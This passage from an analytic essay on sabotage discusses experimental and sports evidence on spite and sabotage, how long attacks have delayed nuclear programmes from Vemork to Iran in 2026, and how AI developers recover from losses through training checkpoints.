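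The prediction was right, but a referee who knows that the first offence carries no penalty may also be quicker to call it. The records would then show more sabotage even if the fighters hadn't changed how they fought. Other differences between the two championships could also matter, since every fight in 2009 took place under the new rule, leaving no comparison group. The study is therefore useful evidence that reducing the penalty for sabotage leads to more of it, but we probably can't use it to estimate how much more.

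### Three points for a win

In the 1990s, Spain's football league raised the reward for a win from two points to three to encourage attacking play. A draw still earned one point and a loss earned none. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found that teams attacked more but also committed more sabotage, and the number of goals did not change.

Chowdhury and Gürtler report that teams started with more attackers and defenders and fewer midfielders, and committed more fouls. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta used attackers and shots to measure effort, and defenders and yellow cards to measure sabotage.

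The study has a better comparison than the judo study because the same teams also played in a competition whose rewards did not change. If a team's fouls rose by four a match in the league and by one in the other competition, the researchers would attribute only the difference of three to the new reward. This removes the effect of anything that changed equally in both competitions, such as a general move towards rougher play. If teams carried their new habits into the other competition, the estimate would be too low.

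It is less clear how well fouls and defenders measure sabotage. A defender who blocks a shot is deliberately lowering the other team's output, and his team gives up an attacker to field him. That fits the definition of sabotage, although it is an ordinary part of football. But some fouls are just badly timed attempts to win the ball. A team that attacks more may also face more counterattacks and commit more fouls trying to stop them.

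The new reward raised the stakes more for leading teams than for trailing ones. Under the old rule, a team ahead by one goal lost one point if its opponent equalised. Under the new rule, it lost two, while the trailing team still gained only one point by equalising. If teams foul more when more points are at stake, fouls should have increased most among teams that were ahead.

Julio del Corral, Juan Prieto-Rodríguez and Rob Simmons (2010) found something similar in the 1994–95 and 1995–96 seasons. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, winning teams became more likely to have a player sent off after the change. Sendings-off were generally less likely when one team had a large lead, which makes sense because another foul would do little to change the result. Stricter refereeing could have increased sendings-off between the two seasons, but it isn't obvious why it would have affected winning teams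 more.

### Handicapped horses

Alasdair Brown and Subhasish Chowdhury (2017) studied British horse racing, where the better horses in a handicap race carry extra weight to make the contest more even. Their study concerns the prediction that contestants sabotage each other more in close contests, and did not test the effect of a larger prize or a lower cost.

Their data covered 9,646 races in 2010. Amegashie describes the sabotage as interference, such as knocking into another horse, forcing it off its line, or stealing another jockey's whip. Participants in handicap races were substantially more likely to interfere than those in other races. The handicaps made the favourite less likely to win, as intended, but the extra interference was a drawback.

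Horses of similar speed also run closer together, which makes accidental collisions more likely. The whip thefts must have been deliberate, but officials have to judge a jockey's intention in most other cases.

The records contain 2,564 alleged cases of interference in 2010, of which 847 led to a guilty verdict. The true number of deliberate acts could be higher or lower, because officials miss some and may mistake accidents for deliberate interference. A comparison between types of race depends less on the total than on whether officials catch the same proportion in each. If they watch close finishes more carefully, they will find more interference in handicap races even if jockeys behave the same way in both types of race.

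## Spite: harm that brings the attacker no gain

Harbring and Irlenbusch's workers sabotaged each other even when everyone received equal pay, so there was nothing to win. One explanation is spite, a willingness to pay to harm someone without material gain, but other motives can also lead to sabotage.

The payoff $\pi_A - k\,\pi_B$, used earlier for relative gains between states, helps to distinguish these explanations. A spiteful person has a positive k however rich B is and whatever B does. An envious person has a positive k only when B is richer. Someone who dislikes inequality also has a positive k when B is richer, but has a negative k when B is poorer and would then rather help B than harm them. People who retaliate have a positive k because B has harmed them, and people who harm pre-emptively have one because they expect B to harm them. A confused person may harm B without meaning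 to.

Experimenters can rule out most of these motives through the design of the game.

| Other explanation | How to rule it out |
|---|---|
| Envy or dislike of inequality | Give both people the same amount of money |
| Retaliation | Let them interact only once |
| Pre-emptive harm | Let only one of them do harm |
| Confusion | Explain the game individually and test understanding |
| Boredom | Offer something else to do |

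The price of harm also gives a rough measure of k. If it costs £1 to destroy £5 of B's money, only someone with a k above 0.2 will pay. If destruction is free, any k above zero is enough.

### Burning other people's money

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) had 116 people, mostly students, play in groups of four. The players first earned money by betting. In each group, the two whose surnames came first in the alphabet also received larger stakes and a gift, and everyone knew this. These two had about £11 each on average, and the others about £6. Each player could then anonymously pay to eliminate the others' money, at 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence per pound.

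Although nobody could gain money by burning other players' money, 62.5% of players did so, and the average player lost almost half of their earnings. The proportion who burnt money did not depend on the price of burning it. The amount burnt fell noticeably only at the highest price, where players still gave up about 15% of their own earnings on average.

Confusion explains little of the burning. Some groups heard an extra explanation, which stressed that burning money could not earn them anything. Among players who seemed to have understood the game, 58% of those who heard the explanation still burnt money, compared with 67% of those who did not hear it.

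Envy and a sense of unfairness explain more. Players burnt more of the richer players' money, and those without gifts particularly targeted others' gift money. Players with gifts targeted betting winnings more, perhaps because they expected the others to attack them anyway. One wrote afterwards that they had burnt the others' money first.

One experiment in *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (Zizzo, 2000) carried out the decisions of only one randomly chosen player, so players had no reason to burn money in anticipation of being attacked. Across the paper's three experiments, 80% of those who burnt or redistributed money took at least as much from richer players as from poorer ones. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reports that people burn less in such one-sided games and respond more to the price of burning. Fear or a sense of unfairness, rather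 than spite, therefore probably caused much of the original burning.

### The joy of destruction

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, designed a game in which both players could expect to earn the same amount. Forty students at Tilburg University rated magazine advertisements for pay. They kept the same partner throughout, and after each round they could destroy up to 80 cents of that partner's earnings at no cost to themselves. In the open version, each player could see exactly what the other had done. In the hidden version, a random draw also destroyed up to €1.60, so victims usually could not tell how much of their loss was deliberate.

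Students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one. Those who had earned less than they could expect their partner to earn did not destroy more, which counts against envy as a motive. The amount students destroyed in the hidden version was also unrelated to their own losses in the previous round, which is evidence against retaliation there. In the open version, destruction was rare until the last round, when it jumped and partners could no longer strike back. Abbink and Sadrieh conclude that fear of retaliation, not kindness, had restrained people.

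However, each student could expect the other to attack. Because destruction was free, even a very weak motive would have been enough to prompt it. Boredom may also have contributed, although the advertisements gave the students something to do. Jeon and Mago describe a 2022 experiment by Müller and colleagues in which offering another activity significantly reduced destruction. Presenting the money as common property almost eliminated it.

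In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) had people play only once and charged them for destroying another player's money. The experiment had an open version and a hidden one, in which chance might destroy the money even if the participant didn't. According to Jeon and Mago, in the results published in 2011, 25.8% of participants paid to destroy money in the hidden version and 10% in the open one, at a price of £1 for every £5 destroyed.

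With only one round, nobody had to fear revenge in either version. The random losses made paying to destroy money less worthwhile, since the money might have disappeared anyway. More people still paid in the version with random losses, probably because those losses could hide what they had done and made them feel less responsible or less exposed.

Many participants who destroyed money expected the other player to do the same. In the hidden version, 56.3% of them expected to lose their own. Those who destroyed money without expecting to lose their own made up about 11% of all participants, compared with 1% to 2% in the open version. These figures may understate spite, because spiteful people may assume that others are spiteful too.

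A better way to remove the fear of attack is to make one player powerless. Jeon and Mago report mixed results from such games. In an experiment by Kessler and colleagues, 15.5% of players still did harm, and in a 2026 online experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues with more than 400 Americans, about 11% did. But in Abbink and de Haan's first-strike game, nobody struck a powerless partner. Players in that game could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave them unable to respond, and the strike rate was 77.8% when both could strike. In a simpler version, Simunovic and colleagues found a rate of 4% against powerless partners and about half when both could strike. The results may differ partly because harm was free in the 2026 experiment, while a first strike cost money.

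### How common unprofitable harm is

*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025), the largest attempt to combine the evidence, pooled 95 studies with 24,086 participants in 38 countries. People did harm at about 30% of opportunities and destroyed about 20% of the maximum possible. There was no sign that journals favoured studies with more destruction. If anything, published studies found less.

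The 30% includes harm done out of fear, anger or a sense of unfairness, so it is not an estimate of how many people are spiteful. The appendix, *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior*, lists frequencies of 22% for money-burning games, 33% for joy-of-destruction games and 48% for contests. The contest figure is especially hard to interpret because some of the harm could help a player win a prize.

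In money-burning and joy-of-destruction games, people harmed others less often when it cost them something. The effect of inequality was less clear. Sanjaya (2023), in *Antisocial behavior in experiments*, reviewed 46 studies and named pure spite and reducing inequality as the main motives. But Karakostas and colleagues found no consistent tendency for people to destroy more when they were at a disadvantage, though they suspect that differences between the experiments may hide such effects.

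Local conditions also affect spite. Jeon and Mago describe a 2014 experiment by Prediger and colleagues with livestock herders in southern Namibia. In areas with poor pasture, 40% paid to destroy another herder's money, compared with 23% in areas with better pasture and a similar culture and political system. Among herders who expected no harm from the other person, the rates were 22% in the poor areas and 7% in the better ones, so fear of attack does not fully explain the gap.

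Extreme heat also made people more destructive in an experiment by Almås and colleagues (2025). In the 2026 experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, learning the other person's political affiliation increased destruction, especially among Democrats, while income differences increased it mainly among Republicans.

### Paying for a better rank

In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014) ranked participants but paid them nothing for winning. The 585 participants, students in Rennes and Lyon, worked in groups of three that changed every period. They earned a fixed €1 a period and could either decode numbers into letters for up to two minutes or read a magazine.

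Some students never learned how the others had done, while the rest saw a ranking. In some of the ranked groups, students could pay 5 cents to remove a point from a rival's score, and in others they could pay 5 cents to add a point to their own. Victims lost points but no money. The table shows average scores in the simplest version of each treatment.

| Treatment | Score from work | Final score |
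|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| Ranking | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| Ranking, can add to own score | 28.1 | 29.0 |
| Ranking, can reduce rivals' scores | 25.5 | 25.1 |

Ranking made people work harder, but the possibility of sabotage canceled most of the gain. As in the envelope-stuffing experiment, reduced effort caused more of the loss than the points that rivals removed.

In a typical period, 6.9% of students paid to lower a rival's score and 15.3% paid to raise their own. Students bought about half as many points of harm as of improvement. This fits the earlier result that, with three equal contestants, an attack on one rival is worth half as much as an improvement, which gains ground on both. But the difference disappeared when the screen showed a gold medal for the best performer and a donkey hat for the worst. In that version, 51% of students sabotaged someone at least once in ten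 periods.

Charness and colleagues argue that these students wanted status. The students mostly attacked the person ranked just above them or someone with the same score, whereas a purely nasty person would attack the best and worst performers alike. Students who had lost points also attacked more in the next period, although their group had changed, so some of the harm was misdirected revenge.

The argument for status is convincing, particularly because many students also paid to improve their rank without changing anyone else's score. Chowdhury and Gürtler reserve "sabotage" for harm done for material benefit, which would exclude these attacks. But if rank counts as a prize, the attacks are ordinary sabotage in a contest that pays no money.

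### Spending too much to win

People in laboratory contests often spend more than the Nash equilibrium predicts. Herrmann and Orzen (2008), in *The appearance of homo rivalis*, link this overspending to spite. They also show that a concern for fairness could in theory produce it, because someone who dislikes finishing behind more than finishing ahead has an extra reason to win.

The original engine contest shows why it is hard to identify the cause. Each firm should spend £25 million to compete for £100 million. Suppose that people playing this game spend £37.5 million on average. Three explanations fit equally well:

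- They are spiteful, with a k of 0.5. Each then spends $(1+k)V/4$, which is £37.5 million.
- They enjoy winning as much as they would enjoy an extra £50 million. The prize is then effectively £150 million, and a quarter of that is £37.5 million.
- Half of them spend £25 million, and the other half pick a number between zero and £100 million at random. The random choices average £50 million, which brings the overall average to £37.5 million.

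An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing the game. With no prize money, people who enjoy winning would still spend something, but people with a k of 0.5 would not. If the opponent were a computer, people would have nobody to spite but would still make mistakes.

Spite is also hard to identify in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. A spiteful bidder who expects to lose can bid more to raise the winner's price, but bidders may also overbid because they mistakenly think it improves their chances at little cost. Karakostas and colleagues find the second explanation compelling and left these auctions out of their analysis because they could not isolate spite. Sheremeta (2016), in *Impulsive Behavior in Competition*, considers impulsiveness as another cause of overspending in contests.

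Competition may itself make people more destructive. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Jauernig and colleagues in which people competed and then played a joy-of-destruction game. Winners destroyed more of the losers' money than other losers did. Envy cannot explain this, because the winners were already ahead.

### How spite changes the choice between effort and sabotage

In a contest for a fixed prize, a positive k encourages effort and sabotage equally, as it does for rival states. The balance shifts if A enjoys the damage itself. Suppose each point that A destroys gives A pleasure worth h, whatever happens to the prize. In the additive contest, A then prefers another pound of sabotage to another pound of effort when

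$$\frac{b\,(gV+h)}{c_s} > \frac{a\,gV}{c_e}$$

The prize V no longer cancels out. When the prize is large, h makes little difference, but as the prize shrinks, contestants lose their reason to exert effort while still taking pleasure in destruction.

The table uses the earlier contest with quadratic costs, where $c_e$ is 0.05, $c_s$ is 0.1 and each point of lead adds one percentage point to the chance of winning. Each firm has a prototype that scores 50, so its rival always has something to destroy. A spiteful firm values each point of damage at £0.2 million. Amounts are in millions of pounds.

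| Prize | Effort spending | Sabotage spending without spite | Sabotage spending with spite | Sabotage's share with spite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 7.2 | 42% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.45 | 49% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 67% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 100% |

Without spite, the firms put a third of their spending into sabotage whenever there is a prize. With spite, they put most of it into sabotage when the prize is below about £48 million, although they then spend little in total.

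A pleasure in destruction that stayed the same at every prize size could explain why Harbring and Irlenbusch's workers sabotaged more than predicted when prizes were small, but not why they sabotaged less than predicted when prizes were largest.

### From anonymous students to firms and states

Spite probably matters less when large organisations compete for large prizes. A student who destroys a few euros in an experiment gives up almost nothing, while a company that attacks a rival risks lawsuits and lost customers. Companies and governments also deal with the same rivals for years, and Karakostas and colleagues found more destruction when people met only once. Managers usually also have more useful options than participants in an experiment where the main choice is whether to destroy money.

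But organisations can also make spite easier for the people who run them. A director who owns 1% of a company bears only £10,000 of the cost of a £1 million attack. Responsibility is easier to hide in a group, too. Jeon and Mago report that in experiments by Bauer and colleagues (2024) with more than 10,000 people, destruction rose from about 4% to 13% when people decided as part of a group and nobody could trace the choice to an individual. It fell markedly when group members had to justify their choices to each other. A board that debates an attack and keeps minutes should therefore be less spiteful than a secretive one.

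Unlike anonymous students, states have histories with one another. Chuah and colleagues found that people in Indonesia who had lived through the conflict in Aceh were more destructive, especially towards members of the other ethnic group. A ruler with similar memories may want to harm an old enemy even at a loss.

Even so, a state that makes an apparently pointless attack may be acting more out of fear than spite. In the first-strike games, people almost never paid to attack someone who could not attack them. When Simunovic and colleagues let players defend themselves instead, most of those who had chosen to strike first switched to defence, which would not have satisfied someone who enjoyed the damage.

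## How long sabotage has delayed weapons programmes

In the contests described so far, output that firm A destroyed was never replaced. A weapons programme, however, can rebuild, find another route to the bomb, or win a bigger budget because of the attack. An attacker should therefore care about the lasting delay, which is how much later the programme reaches its goal after all these responses.

In the additive contest, sabotage was a better use of resources than effort when $b/c_s$ was greater than $a/c_e$, where $b$ is the number of points that a unit of sabotage removes. If an attack destroys three years of work but delays the bomb by only three months, $b$ is a twelfth of what one would estimate from the work destroyed.

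### Damage, repair and delay

Suppose a state needs both nuclear material and a working bomb design, and develops them at the same time. It has a bomb when the slower of the two is ready. If the design takes G years, and an attack changes the time needed for the material from $M_0$ to $M_1$ years, the lasting delay is

$$\max(M_1, G) - \max(M_0, G)$$

All times in the table are in years. Without the attack, the material would have been ready after six years. The attack destroys a plant that takes three years to replace.

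| What the state does next | Material ready | Design ready | Bomb without the attack | Bomb with the attack | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilds the plant | 9 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Switches to another method | 7.5 | 4 | 6 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Switches and spends far more | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Rebuilds, but has a slow design team | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The damage and the repair time are the same in every row, but the bomb is finished anywhere from three years late to one year early.

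Historians can find out when a state built a bomb or gave up, but they can only estimate what it would have done without the attack. If the programme was failing anyway, the attacker may get credit for a delay it didn't cause. Officials who ordered an attack also have a motive to believe the programme was close to success.

### Heavy water from Norway

During the Second World War, German physicists planned to build reactors that used heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Their only source was a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. Forty-one men died in a British attempt to reach it in November 1942. In February 1943 Norwegian saboteurs wrecked the production equipment and all escaped, but the Germans had it working again within months. American bombers hit the plant in November 1943, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy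 water towards Germany.

David Rodman, in a Times of Israel blog post, says the bombing made Germany abandon the plant and so held back its nuclear research. That is plausible for the reactor, since the German physicists still had no working one when the war ended. They had no other source of heavy water and had ruled out graphite, which the American programme used successfully.

The raids probably caused almost no lasting delay to a German bomb. By 1942 Germany had decided against a full-scale bomb programme, and never began the years of industrial work a bomb would have required. The attackers did not know this, so the raids may still have been a sensible precaution.

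### Osirak

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor in Iraq that had not yet started operating. The raid killed a French technician. It lasted less than two minutes and no Israelis died, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). Israeli agents had already damaged the reactor's cores at a French factory in 1979.

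Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as 15 years. Judging that figure requires knowing how quickly the reactor could have produced enough plutonium for a bomb, but the estimates Reiter collects differ by a factor of 25. A sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kg of plutonium, and the Iraqis might have needed more.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
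|---|---|---|
| US Central Intelligence Agency | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| French government | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israeli government | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | 2.4 months |

The US Congressional Research Service was the most pessimistic about the reactor, and thought one warhead would most likely take 10 to 30 years. All the estimates assume that nobody would have intervened, but Reiter thinks France would have. French technicians worked at the site, and diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 conspicuous movements of radioactive rods. The diversion would also have required extra fuel, which France supplied and could have cut off.

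Iraq responded to the raid by expanding its programme and hiding it. Saddam Hussein released his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and told him to build a bomb. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Modern War Institute at West Point puts the increase lower, at tenfold. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins while scientists worked on uranium enrichment elsewhere.

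Tamsett argues that the raid succeeded, because enrichment was a harder route than plutonium and Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War interrupted its work in 1991. Reiter replies that Iraq was getting close. In 1990 Jafar expected Iraq to have enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the raid on Osirak forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. According to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, she found that the earlier programme had been drifting, with little consistent political support for a weapon.

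Reiter, by contrast, thinks Iraq was already trying to build a bomb and writes that Saddam ordered one in December 1979. His source for the order is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom a former weapons inspector accused of exaggerating his experiences. Braut-Hegghammer's account therefore seems more reliable on this point, although Saddam publicly linked the reactor to an Arab atomic weapon in 1975.

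The raid's effect depends heavily on what would have happened without it. Suppose that, after the raid, Iraq would have had enough material for a bomb in 1994 if there had been no Gulf War. If, without the raid, it would have deceived the inspectors and had the material by 1986, the raid caused an eight-year delay. But suppose the inspectors would have stopped it, and Iraq would then have begun secret enrichment in 1986 instead of 1982. At the same pace, it would have had the material in 1998, so the raid brought the date forward by four years. The evidence about inspections and fuel makes the second scenario more likely, though its exact dates are guesses.

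A short delay can be enough if something else stops the programme in the meantime. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, argues that Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor delayed Iraq just long enough, because the Gulf War and the inspections that followed prevented Iraq from ever getting a bomb. Reiter doubts that even that delay was needed, since Iraq still had not solved several problems of bomb design by 1991. Israel also could not have known in 1981 that Saddam would invade Kuwait nine years later and provoke that war.

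### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Centrifuges spin uranium at high speed to separate the type needed for a bomb from the more common type. Security researchers discovered the software in 2010, and most experts believe the United States and Israel created it. It put nearly 1,000 of about 9,000 centrifuges out of action, according to Chris Morton in *A Fierce Domain*.

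Estimates of Stuxnet's effect on Iran's nuclear programme range from speeding it up to delaying it by more than two years. Rebecca Slayton, in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), puts the delay at under three months. Langner, an industrial security consultancy, thinks Stuxnet achieved about as much as an air strike, which an Israeli military official had expected to delay the programme by two or three years.

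The lower estimate fits the physical damage better. Losing a ninth of the centrifuges for a whole year would reduce output by about six weeks' production. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013, an average of nearly 1,500 kg a year. To delay Iran by two years at that rate, Stuxnet would have had to prevent the production of about 3,000 kg, or 40% of what Iran added over the whole period. It could have done this only by causing a lot of disruption beyond the broken centrifuges, such as making engineers afraid to install new ones.

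Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argues that the evidence that Stuxnet had any large effect is circumstantial and that the attack may have benefited Iran. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) summarises her reasons. The attack exposed weaknesses that Iran might not otherwise have found, and after its discovery Iran ran more centrifuges and enriched uranium to higher levels. But Iran may have planned that expansion anyway, so it is weak evidence that Stuxnet helped, and the case for a small delay is stronger than the case for a net benefit.

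Estimates of the cost differ even more. Langner estimates that developing the software cost about $10 million. In *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), an exchange of letters with Lucas Kello, Jon Lindsay cites a report that the US government authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That sum covered more than Stuxnet but excluded the intelligence agencies' existing staff and equipment. The cost per month of delay could be almost anywhere between about $0.4 million ($10 million for two years) and $100 million ($300 million for three months).

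Slayton thinks the attackers probably spent far more than Iran, mainly on intelligence. Breaking into a computer can be cheap, but damaging a machine in a particular way requires knowing how it works, which engineers often don't write down. Once the attack became public, Iran received free advice and software fixes from security experts around the world. The attackers had also limited the damage. As Lindsay explains, they made enrichment less efficient instead of causing a sudden breakdown, which would have revealed them.

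Attacks on other targets may be cheaper, and Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, warns that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. Stuxnet may also have been worth its high cost, since Slayton finds that both sides valued the fate of Iran's programme at much more than they spent on attack or defence.

### Iran since June 2025

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities during a 12-day war. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the bombing destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, whose exact location is unknown. Iran had declared that plant on 12 June to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, which planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began.

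Officials soon gave very different estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a few months in an early assessment that was leaked. President Donald Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said "many years". Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

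Some of these estimates are compatible because they measure different things. Grossi estimated how soon Iran could restart some of its centrifuges, which is closer to a repair time than a lasting delay. Iran could restart a few machines in months and still need years to rebuild its industry. But it might not need the whole industry to make a bomb, because it already had a large stock of highly enriched uranium.

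The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025 (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). After a few weeks of further processing, that would be enough for nine or ten bombs, according to *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran's Nuclear Program. Here's Where That Stands* (Jakes, 2026). Almost all the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches 60%. If Iran can still get to this stock, it has kept most of its enriched uranium even though the bombing destroyed much of the industry that produced it. Iran would still have to turn the uranium into a working weapon.

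The United States and Israel began a second war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and again struck nuclear facilities. Sullivan (2026) reports in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* that one of Trump's stated aims was to ensure that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon. This suggests that the American government was not confident that the first strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by many years. It does not prove this, because the war had other aims, including destroying Iran's missiles.

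Later estimates are no closer together. In *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* (June 2026), the Israeli analyst Ben-Yishai put the delay at three to five years but noted that the uranium remained. In *Five months of war did not stop Iran's nuclear programme* (August 2026, in Hebrew), the Israeli news site Ynet cited experts who thought Iran could build a bomb in less than a year. It also reported that American intelligence believed Iran could still reach the stock at Isfahan.

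Inspectors can't settle the question because Iran has not let them return to the bombed sites. Since June 2025 they have inspected only the Bushehr power station, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while the United States was threatening further attacks. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about the programme, which suggests that it can learn little on its own.

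These attacks have led to far greater losses than the Osirak raid. By late August 2026 the war was using up American military stocks and political support, and Iran was still disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, as Ben Ari describes in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains*. The war had several aims, so not all of these losses should be counted against the delay to the nuclear programme. But even a fraction of them would be a lot to accept if the delay turned out to be less than a year.

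### Why some delays last

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. It finds that peacetime attacks caused modest delays and that wartime attacks delayed programmes less, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were. But the peacetime group consists only of Osirak and Israel's 2007 strike on a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria, so one disputed case has a large influence on the result.

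Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) point out in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their facilities in one place. Destroying a bottleneck can stop a whole programme if there is no substitute. Syria has not rebuilt its reactor. Iraq could not replace Osirak because France refused to help, but enrichment gave it another route. Fuhrmann and Kreps expected an attack on Iran to achieve less because Iran had spread out its facilities, probably had secret ones, and did not depend on foreign experts. They wrongly thought an attack was unlikely, but the missing plant at Isfahan supports their doubts about how well it would work.

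People who have built something once can usually build it again faster, so sabotage delays a programme less when its experts survive. Braut-Hegghammer makes this argument in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011). A state that has mastered enrichment recovers faster than one still doing basic research, and its leaders have invested too much to give up easily. A state still doing basic research may decide that starting again is too expensive. In June 2025 Israel also killed several senior Iranian nuclear scientists, but Iran's programme is decades old and has trained many others.

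This gives attackers a reason to strike early, and Kreps and Fuhrmann find that the successful attacks came well before a threat was imminent. But early attacks are the hardest to justify under international law, and they are more likely to hit a programme that would never have produced a bomb and so delay nothing.

An attacker can try to make up for short delays by striking repeatedly. Suppose a programme needs six more years of work, and a strike every two years destroys one year's progress. The programme then finishes after ten years. If the strikes come every year, it never finishes. But if the state hides and disperses its facilities so that a strike every two years destroys only six months' progress, the programme finishes after seven and a half years. Iraq learned from Soviet intelligence how to disguise its facilities after 1981. In Iran, a suspected nuclear site at Pickaxe Mountain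 was causing alarm by September 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

Braut-Hegghammer doubts that repeated strikes are a lasting solution and argues that attackers also need to address the target's security fears. Otherwise, an attack may convince the target's leaders that they need a bomb to prevent the next one. In contest terms, the attack increases the prize V for the target, whose effort rises in proportion to V when costs are quadratic.

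Suppose an attack adds three years of work to a programme that had six years left. If the target now values a bomb 50% more and works 50% faster, it completes the nine years of work in six, so the attack causes no lasting delay. If it works twice as fast, it has a bomb after four and a half years, sooner than it would have without the attack.

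## What survives an attack on an AI developer

An AI developer, like a nuclear programme, recovers from some losses much faster than others. It can restore a lost file in minutes if it has another copy, but may need years to replace a destroyed data centre.

| What a developer needs | How it recovers | What slows recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Load a copy | The only copies were at one site, or are corrupted |
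| Code and data | Load a copy, or write and collect them again | The same, and some data may be irreplaceable |
| Chips, buildings and power | Repair, rent or rebuild | Shortages, and the risk of another attack |
| Research knowledge | Ask colleagues, read records, learn from rivals | Few people have it |
| Staff | Hire and train | Experts are rare and may leave |

The developer needs all of these at once, so, as with a bomb's material and design, whichever recovers most slowly sets the delay.

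### Restarting from a saved state

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. It can occupy tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, for weeks or months. With so many machines, something often breaks, so developers regularly save the state of the run in a file called a checkpoint. According to *MoFa* (2025), a checkpoint contains the model's weights, the state of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the seeds of the random number generators. After a failure, the developer isolates the fault, loads the last checkpoint and resumes the run.

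When a training run stops, it loses the work done since its last checkpoint, plus the time it takes to restart. *PHOENIX* (2026) cites figures showing that runs on about 100,000 GPUs commonly save a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes at 20 seconds a step. Restarting takes about 10 minutes. A run therefore loses about 43 minutes if it stops just before a save, and 27 minutes on average if it stops at a random moment. The average loss is about 44,000 hours of GPU time, but only 0.02% of a 90-day run.

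Developers already put up with many such stoppages. Meta finished training its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, despite an interruption every 3 hours on average over 54 days (*GoCkpt*, 2025), or about 430 in total. *GoCkpt* also describes a run that restarted more than 105 times and never went more than 2.8 days without stopping. Larger runs fail more often, and *PHOENIX* includes a figure of about one failure every 18 minutes.

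Restarting on the same hardware doesn't fix every failure. *Leto* (2026) reports that it fixed 73% of failures in a study of 256 GPUs, but only 22.7% across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. A developer with a very large run therefore probably needs spare machines as well as saved files.

Checkpoints give much less protection if failures come faster than saves. Let M be the average running time between failures, T the time between saves and R the time needed to restart. If failures come at random, the average time it takes to get from one save to the next is

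$$(M+R)\left(e^{T/M}-1\right)$$

where e is again 2.718, not effort. Dividing T by this gives the share of time that turns into lasting progress.

| Time between failures | Time between saves | Restart time | Time that becomes lasting progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 33 minutes | 10 minutes | 86% |
| 18 minutes | 33 minutes | 10 minutes | 22% |
| 18 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 10 minutes | 59% |
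| 18 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 1 minute | 86% |

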